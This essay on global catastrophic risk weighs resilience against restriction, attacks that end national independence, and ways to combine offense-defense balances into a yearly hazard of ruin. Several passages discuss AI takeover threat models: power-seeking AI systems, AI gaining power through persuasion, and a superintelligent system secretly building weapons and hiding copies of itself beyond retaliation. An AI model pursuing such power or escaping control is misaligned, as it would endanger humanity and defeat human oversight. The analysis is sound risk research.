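### How ready anyone is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to withstand a shock, keep working through it, repair the damage and adjust afterwards. It lists measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders and planning responses to cyberattacks, and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

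*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a country could cope with AI-related risks. It sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as poor public health. Coping capacity covers what a country can use in the first days, such as emergency services and medicine stocks. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training more security engineers.

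When they tried this on Australia using public data, they didn't attempt an overall score because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources were also rankings, which show only how Australia compares with other countries, and a country can rank first and still be unprepared. They found a useful index for biological threats but none for cybersecurity that published its components. Some of the indicators they suggest are very indirect, such as using the number of people on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate the supply of security experts.

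Covid-19 tested the biological index, the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for readiness, but both then had high death rates from the disease. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) later adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, although the United States remained an exception.

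The same feature can help in one disaster and hurt in another. In *No Place to Hide*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 studies and found no place on Earth that is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Islands can close their borders to a disease, but they suffer when ships stop bringing fuel. Australia did best across the most scenarios, but the researchers consider continued trade essential even there. Their evidence is thin, because they counted a feature as helpful after a single mention in one study. They also found that effective government and low inequality, which a country cannot stockpile, tend to help in all kinds of disaster.

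Spending is as hard to judge as readiness. Bernardi and his co-authors cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of the money spent on climate change goes to adapting to it. They give no such figure for advanced AI, but say most efforts go into changing the systems or restricting access to them.

### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience rather than on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They doubt that anyone could enforce such a restriction once the knowledge is widespread, and they think it would make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on one of a few approved models, a flaw in that model exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Windows.

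They would put most defenses closer to the harm. An AI system that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email provider can check where the link leads. Governments can also invest in backups and trained staff without first settling how AI will develop, because both are useful in any case.

Bernardi and colleagues agree that restriction gets weaker with time. Training GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. Developers can add safeguards, but people who can download a model can cheaply remove them. Bernardi and colleagues still want to keep restrictions, alongside adaptation.

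Resilience also suits a world of many powers because each power can build its own backup supplies without anyone's permission. A strict worldwide restriction may need a central enforcer, which such a world is meant to avoid.

But some disasters could overwhelm any response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a disaster may spread too fast for people to act, or may already be global when they first notice it, as with a disease that has a long incubation period. They add that someone who is trying to kill everyone can study the survival plans and attack those too. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, no amount of stored food or practice at recovery would be enough against them. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create new dangers faster than society can adapt, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

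Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case where damage is repairable, as in most cyberattacks, but a weaker one for contagious weapons. Even for those weapons, their doubts about enforcement count mostly against restrictions that have to hold forever. If a country needs eight years to equip its essential workers with respirators, and knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus would otherwise spread in five, a restriction only needs to delay that spread by three years.

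### Costs, neglect and unequal protection

Spare capacity sits idle most of the time, and the company that pays for it often gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a power company could spend $2 million a year on spare transformers to avoid a 1 percent yearly chance of a blackout that would cost it $100 million. The spares would save the company an average of only $1 million a year. If the blackout would also cost its customers $300 million, the spares are worth $4 million a year to the company and its customers together, but the company won't buy them without a subsidy or a legal requirement.

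Governments also lose interest between disasters. In 2006 California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and a stockpile that included 2,400 ventilators and some 50 million respirator masks. According to a 2020 investigation by the Los Angeles Times and Reveal, the state stopped funding the program in 2011 to save about $5.8 million a year. Voters give politicians little reason to keep funding preparedness. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, but they found that American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparedness.

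The limited protection available tends to go to people who can pay for it. *Methane Single Cell Protein* expects the bacteria to retail for $3 to $5 per dry kilogram and calls this affordable. Someone living mostly on such food would need roughly half a kilogram a day, which would cost $1.50 to $2.50. Hundreds of millions of people now live on less than $3 a day. Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that poorer regions may be unable to pay for the more complex plants. A famine could then leave the richest powers intact and ruin the others, reducing the number of independent states.

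Unequal protection can also remove one deterrent to using contagious weapons, the risk that the disease will spread back to the attacker. By one account, when Japanese forces spread disease in eastern China in 1942, some 10,000 of their own soldiers fell ill as a result and 1,700 died.

Let G be what a state would gain by an epidemic in an unprotected rival, and L what it would lose if the same epidemic reached its own unprotected people. If u is the share of the damage that the rival's defenses prevent and v the share that its own prevent, the attack pays when

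G × (1 − u) > L × (1 − v).

Suppose G is 30 and L is 100. With no defenses on either side, the attacker would gain 30 and lose 100, so it doesn't attack. If both sides prevent 60 percent of the damage, the attacker would gain 12 and lose 40, which still leaves it worse off. But if the rival prevents 60 percent and the attacker prevents 90 percent, the attacker would gain 12 and lose 10. Both countries are then much better protected than at the start, but the attacker would now gain more than it loses.

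The calculation leaves out retaliation, which would make an attack less attractive, and it assumes defenses reduce the damage gradually. But if the rival's masks, clean air and vaccines push R below 1, the epidemic dies out there and the attacker gains almost nothing. The risk is therefore greatest while one power is well ahead and the others are still exposed. A vaccine against one pathogen is the most worrying kind of lead, because only the attacker knows which disease is coming and it can vaccinate its people under another pretext. Air-cleaning equipment in every school and office protects against many airborne diseases and would be much harder to install in secret.

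## Attacks that end independence without mass death

German troops entered Denmark before dawn on April 9, 1940, and the Danish government surrendered the same morning. Fewer than thirty Danish soldiers died. Two months later the Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania with hardly any fighting, though mass deportations followed. The Baltic states did not regain their independence until 1991. Denmark regained its independence in 1945 because there were still free powers able to defeat Germany, and if Germany had beaten them all, nobody would have been left to liberate Denmark.

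These cases are a serious objection to weighting domains by how many people an attack could kill. A country can lose its independence even if nearly all its people survive. An attack could do this by opening the way to a worse attack, giving one power a lasting lead, or recurring faster than people can repair the damage. Fear could also lead governments to hand their independence to someone else.

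### Blinding nuclear command

People can repair most of the damage from cyberattacks, but a country that relies on nuclear weapons for its safety may not have time. Suppose Eastland has 100 missile launchers that move around its forests, and Northland can find and destroy a tenth of the remaining ones every hour. If malware keeps orders from reaching the crews for six hours, about 53 launchers (100 × 0.9⁶) are left, and Eastland can still retaliate. After a full day, only about eight are left. Technicians may then restore the network, but the other launchers are gone, so Eastland might have to accept Northland's terms and lose its independence, even though none of its cities had been destroyed.

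In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) doubts that anyone could build a "kill switch" that permanently shut down a rival's nuclear command, since the victim would eventually find ways to send orders without electronics. He expects at most a "pause button", and even that would probably work unevenly because nuclear states tend to run several command systems side by side. A day-long pause across a whole arsenal is therefore close to the worst case.

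Leaders' fear of such an attack may be more dangerous than the attack itself. A government that finds malware in its command network can't quickly tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing sabotage. Malware aimed at conventional forces can also spread to nuclear ones, since every nuclear state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry either kind of weapon. And the victim may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

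A government might conclude that it is under attack even without finding malware. Acton points out that a sophisticated cyberattack may leave no sign until a missile launch fails. If a worn-out component breaks during a crisis, the operators also have a reason to blame hackers rather than themselves.

Precautions against hacking can add to the danger. A government may remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized launches because it fears that hackers could jam them, or it may let more officers launch without orders from the capital. In the war-game study *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) concluded that players' overconfidence in their own cyber weapons was a greater danger than their fear of being hacked. Overconfidence gave them an incentive to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively, while fear encouraged them to delegate or automate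 launch authority.

The layout of the network affects both the chance of a successful attack and the risk of a misunderstanding. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) argues that many small sensors with several routes between them are harder to disable than a few large ones. For most of the nuclear age, a handful of satellites gave warning of missile launches, so losing two or three could blind a superpower. Today the United States collects data from many more sensors but sends it to a few large processing centers that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy who attacks one of these centers to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) warned that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly reach such shared equipment, even in space or far from the fighting. Separate networks with many small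 parts would be safest, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

Schneider thinks the worst attacks are those that exploit trust in data. A commander whose screen goes dead knows something is wrong, but one whose screen shows false missiles or hides real ones may act on what it shows. A Nuclear Threat Initiative study group cites a 2013 Pentagon study that warned of both false alarms and commanders who no longer trusted their control over their own forces. The organization's later study (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's potential benefits, but also identifies new routes to escalation. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) calls the mixing of conventional and nuclear missions arguably a bigger concern than the use of AI in nuclear command.

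The evidence that any of this would lead to nuclear war is thin. Schneider complains that much of the literature rests on guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. Researchers who have studied real cyber operations, war games and survey experiments have found little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. But most of the real operations had limited physical effects, and a power cut in Ukraine is weak evidence about how a president would react to malware in a nuclear command center. The danger is plausible enough to justify modest precautions, such as requiring a head of government to approve any cyber operation against another state's nuclear systems.

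Acton also suggests that nuclear states should promise not to hack one another's nuclear systems. Nobody could verify the promise by inspection, but a state that broke it would risk discovery and a similar attack in return. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and three years later American officials reported that Chinese activity had declined. Acton admits that such steps fall far short of solving the problem.

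### A lead that becomes permanent

Amodei thinks people should probably worry much more about AI being used to seize power than about terrorists using it. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, run by powerful AI, that could defeat any army and then follow every citizen around. Occupying a hostile country has always required people. A common rule of thumb among military planners is 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or a million for a country of 50 million. Automated forces would remove that requirement, along with the chance that some soldiers would refuse cruel orders.

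A country with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them against an invader. Amodei isn't sure this would work against a rival with far better AI, which might find the country's submarines, manipulate the people who run its nuclear forces or hack the satellites that detect launches. A nuclear response might also never make sense if a foreign government gained control gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, because no single step would look like an invasion.

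The law may add to this problem. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that defenders who use AI have to obey the law while an attacker can ignore it. A security company can't clean up somebody else's servers, and the police usually need a crime to act on. An AI system that gained power entirely by persuading people might never commit one. But defenders have money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities, and otto.barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain.

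These scenarios are possibilities rather than forecasts, and Amodei concedes that nuclear deterrence may still hold. His remedy also sits awkwardly with a world of many powers. He wants a coalition of democracies to become predominant in AI so that it can contain autocracies and limit what they do with the technology. A coalition that strong could end the plural order itself. (He also warns that several AI powers could balance each other abroad while each crushed dissent at home, so a plural order can survive without much freedom in it.)

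*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives a simple model of when a lead becomes permanent. They consider AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the arithmetic also suits states that use AI. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, D the time its rival needs to prepare a defense, and L how far the rival lags behind. The leader wins if

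A < L + D.

In a fast race, even a cheap and quick defense may not be enough. Suppose an attack takes ten weeks to prepare and a defense takes four. A rival that is eight weeks behind will be ready after twelve weeks and lose, even though defending takes less than half as long as attacking. If it is only five weeks behind, it will be ready after nine weeks and survive.

The times are uncertain in practice. In one of the paper's examples, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defense 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The defender is ready 12 units early on average. The standard deviation of that margin is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4, so the leader wins only about 3 times in 1,000. With an average lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, the leader is almost certain to win.

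Sabotage and theft change the lag. Suppose the rival that is five weeks behind loses a data center to malware and needs two weeks to restore it. It will now be ready after 11 weeks, one week too late. Nobody has died and engineers have repaired all the damage, yet the rival loses its independence permanently. Theft can shorten the lag, because a country that steals the leader's model catches up, which may keep the number of powers from falling to one. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects. If the trailing powers carried out that sabotage against the leader, it would also shorten the lag.

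But a leader who can win may still choose not to attack. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, peace 60 and a failed attack −100, because the victim would retaliate. With a 92 percent chance of success, attacking is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = 84, so it attacks. If it has to defeat three such rivals, and its chances against them are independent, its chance of beating all three is 0.92³, or about 78 percent. Attacking is then worth about 56, less than peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude more generally that more rivals, harsher punishment for failure and uncertainty about who is ahead all make an attack less attractive.

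This protection weakens if all three rivals use the same software, because the leader could defeat them all through the same flaw, and its chance would go back toward 92 percent. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so the lag may also grow, even for rivals who start close behind.

### Attacks that outpace repair

If an attack cuts off 60 percent of a city's water and crews restore it steadily over ten days, the city loses the equivalent of three days' supply. One such attack every 30 days reduces the city's water by 10 percent on average, and one every ten days reduces it by 30 percent. If attacks are more frequent than that, each one hits before crews have finished repairing the damage from the last.

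Suppose the attacks come every eight days, each knocks out 60 percent of normal capacity, and crews can restore 6 percent a day. The first attack leaves 40 percent. Service recovers to 88 percent before the second attack, 76 before the third, 64 before the fourth and 52 before the fifth, which shuts the water off completely. After that, service climbs from zero to 48 percent between attacks and averages 24 percent. Shortening the interval by two days therefore raises the average loss from 30 to 76 percent. If each attack instead destroys 60 percent of whatever is still working, the average loss rises less, settling at 44 percent.

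A government in this position might accept a foreign power's terms to get the water running again, or be unable to resist an invasion. The best evidence against expecting a quick surrender is Ukraine, which has kept fighting with equipment and air defenses from abroad even though Russia has repeatedly bombed its power grid since October 2022. If several powers were attacked this way at once, they would have fewer spare transformers to send one another.

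Cyberattacks are also harder to repeat than missile strikes. Acton notes that malware usually stops working once the victim has found it and fixed the flaw it used. An attack every eight days for a year could therefore require about 46 different flaws, and each attack would give the victim another chance to work out who was responsible. AI that finds flaws with little effort would make repeated attacks easier, unless the water company can use it to find and fix the flaws first.

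### Giving up independence out of fear

Fear of a weapon could end a world of many powers before anyone uses the weapon. Bostrom says today's world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments can't reliably stop small groups inside their borders from doing great harm, no institution can reliably stop governments from doing so, and among billions of people a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. If a technology ever lets such people do it easily, he thinks, devastation is almost certain unless the world leaves this condition.

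Reducing the number of dangerous people would help little. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause mass destruction, and the number needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the group to 500 prevents disaster only if more than 500 were needed. If the chances are also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, the probability of that is log 2/log 1,000, or about 10 percent. Bostrom puts the reduction in risk at 5 or 10 percent.

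Bostrom therefore turns to policing. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers if it detects suspicious activity. At $140 per person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly 1 percent of world output. A plotter could still work in any country that refused to take part, so a global authority would have to make every government cooperate. For this danger, he adds, it would be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose the scheme in an emergency.

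He says the case for these measures is roughly as strong as the likelihood that such a technology is coming, but he doesn't claim that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. He acknowledges that despots could use the measures to crush rebellions. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never let anyone try an alternative.

Critics of world government see that last danger as a reason not to create one. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian states have been unstable partly because people inside them could see freer and richer countries abroad, and that a world government would have no such neighbors. Amodei also warns of a "true panopticon" and would treat some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity. An enforcer would end the plural order even if it never abused its power.

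Policing on this scale would also have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wants mass destruction, about 8,000 people do, and a system that stops 99.9 percent of them still misses eight. A world of many powers might survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight epidemics that each killed a billion people. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, jailing all 8,000 plotters would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people.

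Bostrom's argument works best for a weapon that is cheap, devastating and impossible to defend against, and nobody has yet found one. For more limited dangers he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for workers in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA. Several powers could each do this at home and inspect one another. Bostrom worries that governments might not agree in time to control a new weapon, and points out that the superpowers never got rid of their nuclear weapons despite decades of fear. That is a good reason to start early on narrow agreements. It also suggests that a world government is unlikely to come about by consent, which leaves a dominant superpower as the alternative. Defenses that let people survive an epidemic would weaken the case for either.

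### If nobody can survive or punish the attack

A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at almost everything, might carry out an attack that no victim could survive or punish. It could invent a weapon nobody had thought of, build it underground or in space, and keep copies of itself where retaliation couldn't reach them. In a comment on the essay by otto.barten and Martin, Seth Herd argues that the defenses they propose would help against AI at roughly human level but not against a truly superhuman strategist. He sees them as a stopgap for months or years.

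One reply is that rivals who detect the preparations could stop the weapon before it is finished, so they wouldn't need to be able to survive it. Secret factories need energy, materials and transport, which others may notice. If rivals have a 10 percent chance of noticing a hidden program each month, they have a 92 percent chance of noticing it within two years (1 − 0.9²⁴). They could then sabotage it or threaten the people behind it, who probably can't move everything they value into space.

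But a superintelligent system might finish in three months, and the chance of noticing the program in time would then be only 27 percent. Rivals with comparable systems could search better, which might bring that chance back up. Detection and deterrence are therefore a reasonable answer while the leading powers have similar capabilities and building a weapon still takes time, but a poor one if one power is far ahead. This gives the powers a strong reason to agree on limits before any of them gains such a lead.

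### Ranking the domains on two scales

Besides deaths, severity can also be measured by how many powers would lose the ability to refuse a foreign ruler's orders or to govern themselves at all, and for how long. The table ranks each domain by the worst a campaign could plausibly do, with 1 the most severe. The rankings are rough judgments and don't reflect how likely such a campaign is.

| Domain | Rank by deaths | Rank by lost independence | How independence would end |
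|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1 | 2 | Most of the great powers collapse, or one disarms the others |
| Biological | 2 | 3 | States collapse, or accept an enforcer out of fear |
| Conventional, including automated forces | 3 | 1 | One power occupies the others and stays |
| Cyber | 4 | 4 alone, higher in support of another attack | A temporary failure gives a rival its opening |

Nuclear weapons rank first by deaths because the warheads already exist, whereas a pathogen that could kill billions may not. Biological weapons could rank first if people learn to design such a pathogen. Conventional war ranks third, although the Second World War killed more than 60 million people, nearly all without nuclear weapons.

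Conventional conquest moves to the top when attacks are ranked by lost independence, because the conqueror is still there afterwards. Survivors of a nuclear war or an epidemic would face terrible conditions, but perhaps nobody could stop them from founding new states. A conqueror would have every reason to prevent new states, and automated forces might make it possible to do so indefinitely. For now, nuclear deterrence and the lack of such forces make a conquest of all the great powers unlikely.

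Cyberattacks rank last on both scales if nothing follows them, since malware can't hold territory. Their rank by lost independence depends on what else the attacker has ready. A country that loses nuclear command for a day may suffer little harm unless a rival can find its missiles, in which case it may lose its independence.

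## Combining the domains: averages, weakest links and thresholds

Two governments can agree on the balance between attack and defense in every domain and still disagree about whether a world of many powers can last, because different rules for combining these balances can give opposite answers. In The Course Correct, a series of essays on the risks of AI and biotechnology, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026) tries out an average but leaves the choice of rule open.

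### Averages

The essay starts with pairs of countries. Each pair has two balances, one for each direction of attack, and their product roughly indicates whether the pair leans toward war. Suppose Northland must spend $3 to overcome each dollar of Eastland's defenses, a balance of 3, but must spend $6 to hold off each dollar of attack from Eastland, a balance of 1/6. The product is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. Attacking is hard for Northland and easy for Eastland, but both find it easier than defending, so both have a reason to strike first.

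For a world with several such pairs, the essay tries the geometric mean of their balances, which multiplies the n balances and takes the nth root. One pair might have a balance of 3, and another, in which one country has contagious weapons, a balance of 1/50. Their geometric mean is √(3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.24, or about 1 to 4.

The same rule can combine domains. Suppose the balance is 0.25 in cyber, 0.5 in biology and 3 in conventional war. (These ratios are invented, as are the attack rates and chances of ruin in later examples.) The geometric mean is (0.25 × 0.5 × 3)^(1/3) = 0.72, so offense has the advantage overall.

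An ordinary average would be worse than the geometric mean, because the side it favors can depend on which way people write the ratio. Here, the attacker's cost divided by the defender's averages 1.25, which favors defense. But dividing the defender's cost by the attacker's gives 4, 2 and 1/3, and their average of 2.11 would suggest that defense costs about twice as much as attack. The geometric mean favors the same side either way.

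But a very strong defense in one domain can hide a weak one in another. If new fortifications raise the conventional balance from 3 to 30, the geometric mean rises to 1.55, which favors defense, even though the defense against a biological attack is as weak as before.

An obvious remedy is to give the more dangerous domains more weight. With weights of 0.05 for cyber, 0.75 for biology and 0.2 for conventional war, the mean is

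0.25^0.05 × 0.5^0.75 × 30^0.2 = 1.10.

Biology now counts for three-quarters of the total, and the mean still favors defense.

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, explain why weights don't help. They studied the indexes that governments use to rank countries, most of which are weighted sums. In a weighted sum, a weight sets how much of one item makes up for the loss of another, even though people choose the weights to show how important each item is. In an index of sustainable development, for example, enough economic growth can make up for any amount of environmental destruction.

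A weighted geometric mean has the same flaw, because its logarithm is a weighted sum. With these weights, multiplying the conventional balance by 2^(0.75/0.2), or about 13, makes up for halving the biological one. The mean passes 1 once the conventional balance reaches 19. If biology's weight rises to 0.9 and the conventional weight falls to 0.05, the conventional balance has to reach about a million, so a large enough weight on biology makes the problem unlikely in practice. But the conventional weight is then so small that having no army would hardly affect a country's mean.

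Munda and Nardo recommend that weights meant to express importance be used with a rule that doesn't allow such trades. One family of rules, which goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, compares two options item by item and adds up the weights of the items on which each does better. Suppose one policy raises the conventional balance from 3 to 30 and another raises the biological balance from 0.5 to 0.6. The biological policy wins by 0.75 to 0.2, the weights of the two domains. It would also win if it raised the balance only to 0.51, because the size of an improvement doesn't affect the result. And since the rule only ranks options, a government can't use it to judge whether the winner is good enough.

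### Weakest links

The weakest-link rule has an exact form in economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied how much of a shared good a community gets when each member decides alone how much to contribute. Economists had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that it sometimes gets only the smallest,

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

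as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In other cases only the largest contribution counts, which he called the best-shot rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with a city's defenses. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders or on the height of its lowest point, and if there are several walls, only the highest may matter.

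The cyber balance is the lowest of the three, at 0.25. Raising the conventional balance to 30 doesn't change the minimum, so a strong army can no longer make up for a weakness in another domain. But under this rule the cyber balance sets the result, even though people can repair most of the damage from cyber attacks.

A natural correction is to take the minimum only over domains where an attack can pass the ruin threshold. Suppose these are biology and conventional war. The minimum is then 0.5, in biology, and again no amount of fortification changes it. otto.barten and Martin propose a similar rule for AI systems that try to seize power. Their "single domain theorem" holds that if offense wins in even one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defense fails. This follows almost from the meaning of "sufficient", so the real dispute is about which domains qualify, and they admit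 that this is unclear. (In their own speculative table of balances, offense has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyber. On those figures, the plain minimum would also be biology.)

Some rules fall between the sum and the minimum. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to his earlier paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result for the three domains is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.3, well in favor of defense. Any weight on the strongest domain lets its high value offset low values in the others, as an average does.

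Hirshleifer was writing about people rather than domains, so his result can also be applied to the powers themselves. Under the weakest-link rule, communities neglect a shared good less than when contributions add up, presumably because nobody can count on others to make up for their own neglect. But Varian shows that when members differ, the member with the least to gain for its effort determines everyone's safety. If a dangerous virus could escape from any country's laboratories, the country that cares least about laboratory safety largely determines the risk for all the powers.

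*The Weakest Link Fallacy* objects that nobody designs a secure system as a chain. Engineers build in surplus strength, so that a plane can lose an engine and keep flying. This is true of the layers of defense within a domain. Lohn lists both "attackers must penetrate all defenses" and "attackers only need one success" among the asymmetries of cyber conflict. Both can be true because a hacker may have to get past a firewall, a password and an alarm to enter one network, yet have a thousand networks to choose from. A disease might likewise have to get past detection, masks and vaccines, but a country that stops it can still lose a war, because defenses in one domain don't back up those in another.

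The minimum also makes a world with several weak points look as safe as a world with one. German engineers met a similar problem during the Second World War. According to a textbook chapter on the website Technocrazed, engineers first assumed that a rocket would be as reliable as its weakest part, and then that it would be as reliable as its average part. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) recounts that the first ten V-1 missiles all failed despite the effort to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser worked out that if a missile flies only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities. A missile with 300 parts that each work 99 percent of the time would work only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

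Domains are like the missile's parts if ruin in any one of them ends the plural order. If each of three domains has a 90 percent chance of getting through a century without ruin, the order has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of lasting that long.

### A yearly hazard

Lusser's product needs chances of survival, which a cost ratio can't supply. Suppose that in domain i attackers succeed nᵢ times a year on average, and that each success has a chance qᵢ of passing the ruin threshold. The expected number of ruinous attacks a year, which statisticians call the hazard, is

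h = n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + n₃q₃ + …

If such attacks come independently at a steady rate of h per year, the chance of having none for T years is e^(−hT). Adding the hazards is equivalent to multiplying the chances of survival, so this is Lusser's law in another form.

Suppose there are 0.02 successful biological attacks a year, or one every 50 years, each with a 1 in 10 chance of ending the plural order, and that no conventional conquest succeeds. The annual hazard is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Because the risk of ruin compounds, the order lasts a century with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. Now suppose there are also 1,000 successful cyberattacks a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the order.

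| | Successes a year | Chance that one is ruinous | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.02 | 1 in 10 | 0.002 | 0.82 |
| Cyber | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.37 |
| Both | | | 0.012 | 0.30 |

A cyberattack here is 10,000 times less likely to be ruinous than a biological attack, but cyberattacks are 50,000 times as common, so they contribute five times as much to the hazard. A rule that considered only domains with high worst-case damage might have left cyberattacks out.

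The cyber figure is probably much too high, though. A thousand successes a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the plural order, carry about the same risk as one very large attack a year with a 1 in 100 chance. Johansmeyer's list averages close to one cyber catastrophe a year over 27 years, and few people who looked at it would say that each had a 1 percent chance of ending that order. The example still shows that a common kind of attack can matter more than a rare one, even if each attack is much less likely to be ruinous.

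The cost ratio, which isn't in the formula, affects the hazard only because cheaper attacks tend to be more frequent and to succeed more often. A defense-dominant domain can therefore contribute a lot to the hazard while an offense-dominant one contributes almost nothing.

### Resilience, attacks that coincide, and deterrence

The number of successes in a domain is the number of attempts, aᵢ, times the share that succeed, sᵢ, so the hazard is aᵢ × sᵢ × qᵢ. Terrorism researchers use much the same formula. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviewed more than 60 articles and reports and found that most define risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond roughly to a, s and q.

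Resilience lowers q. If stored food, spare transformers and respirators halved the chance of ruin from every kind of attack, the hazard in the example would fall from 0.012 to 0.006 and the chance of lasting a century would rise from 0.30 to 0.55. But q also depends on n, since an attack does more damage when crews are still repairing damage from the previous one. At 10,000 cyberattacks a year, each could be more likely to cause ruin than at 1,000.

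Attacks that coincide can lower or raise the total. If biological and conventional ruin each have a yearly chance of 1 percent and are independent, the chance of at least one is 1.99 percent. If both could come only from the same great war, and always came together, it would be 1 percent. A software company's manual, PTC's *Product Rule*, makes the same point about machines. When one shock breaks two parts that a machine can't do without, the machine is more reliable than the product of their reliabilities suggests. (For backups it is the other way round, because a common-cause failure disables them together.)

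Two attacks may do more damage together than separately. Hospitals can cope with many epidemics and most cyberattacks, but perhaps not with a severe epidemic while their computers are down. So the formula needs an extra term for combinations, including cases in which damage in one domain enables an attack in another. If a serious cyberattack and an epidemic coincide once a century and have a 30 percent chance of causing ruin together, they add 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 to the hazard, which is more than the 0.002 from biology alone.

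Deterrence lowers a, the number of attempts, which is how several powers have lived with nuclear weapons even though s is close to 1 and q is high. If deterrence fails once in 1,000 years, and each nuclear war has an even chance of ending the plural order, the annual hazard is 0.0005, a quarter of the biological figure. If deterrence fails once a century, the annual hazard is 0.005.

Attackers, unlike earthquakes, also respond to what defenders do, which makes fixed attack rates the formula's weakest point. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who studies the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. He avoids the two that the defender thinks most likely, because the defender will be ready for them, and the two least likely, because they may not work. He chooses the one in the middle, so the ranking is wrong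 because he used it to pick his attack.

Brown and Cox also show that the formula can mislead a defender who keeps the estimates secret. Suppose an attacker can try plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the toll to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the attacker's better choice, so the defender might protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A in the 40 percent of cases where B would fail. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

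Attackers switching domains could matter more than attackers switching targets. Suppose better network security stops 100 successful cyberattacks a year, which lowers the hazard by 100 × 1/100,000 = 0.001. One extra successful biological attack every hundred years would cancel this gain, because 0.01 × 0.1 is also 0.001. That would happen if 1 in 10,000 of the thwarted hackers turned to biology and succeeded. Most hackers want money or secrets, so they have no reason to switch. But someone who wants to end the existing order might, which is a reason to close off the most dangerous domains first.

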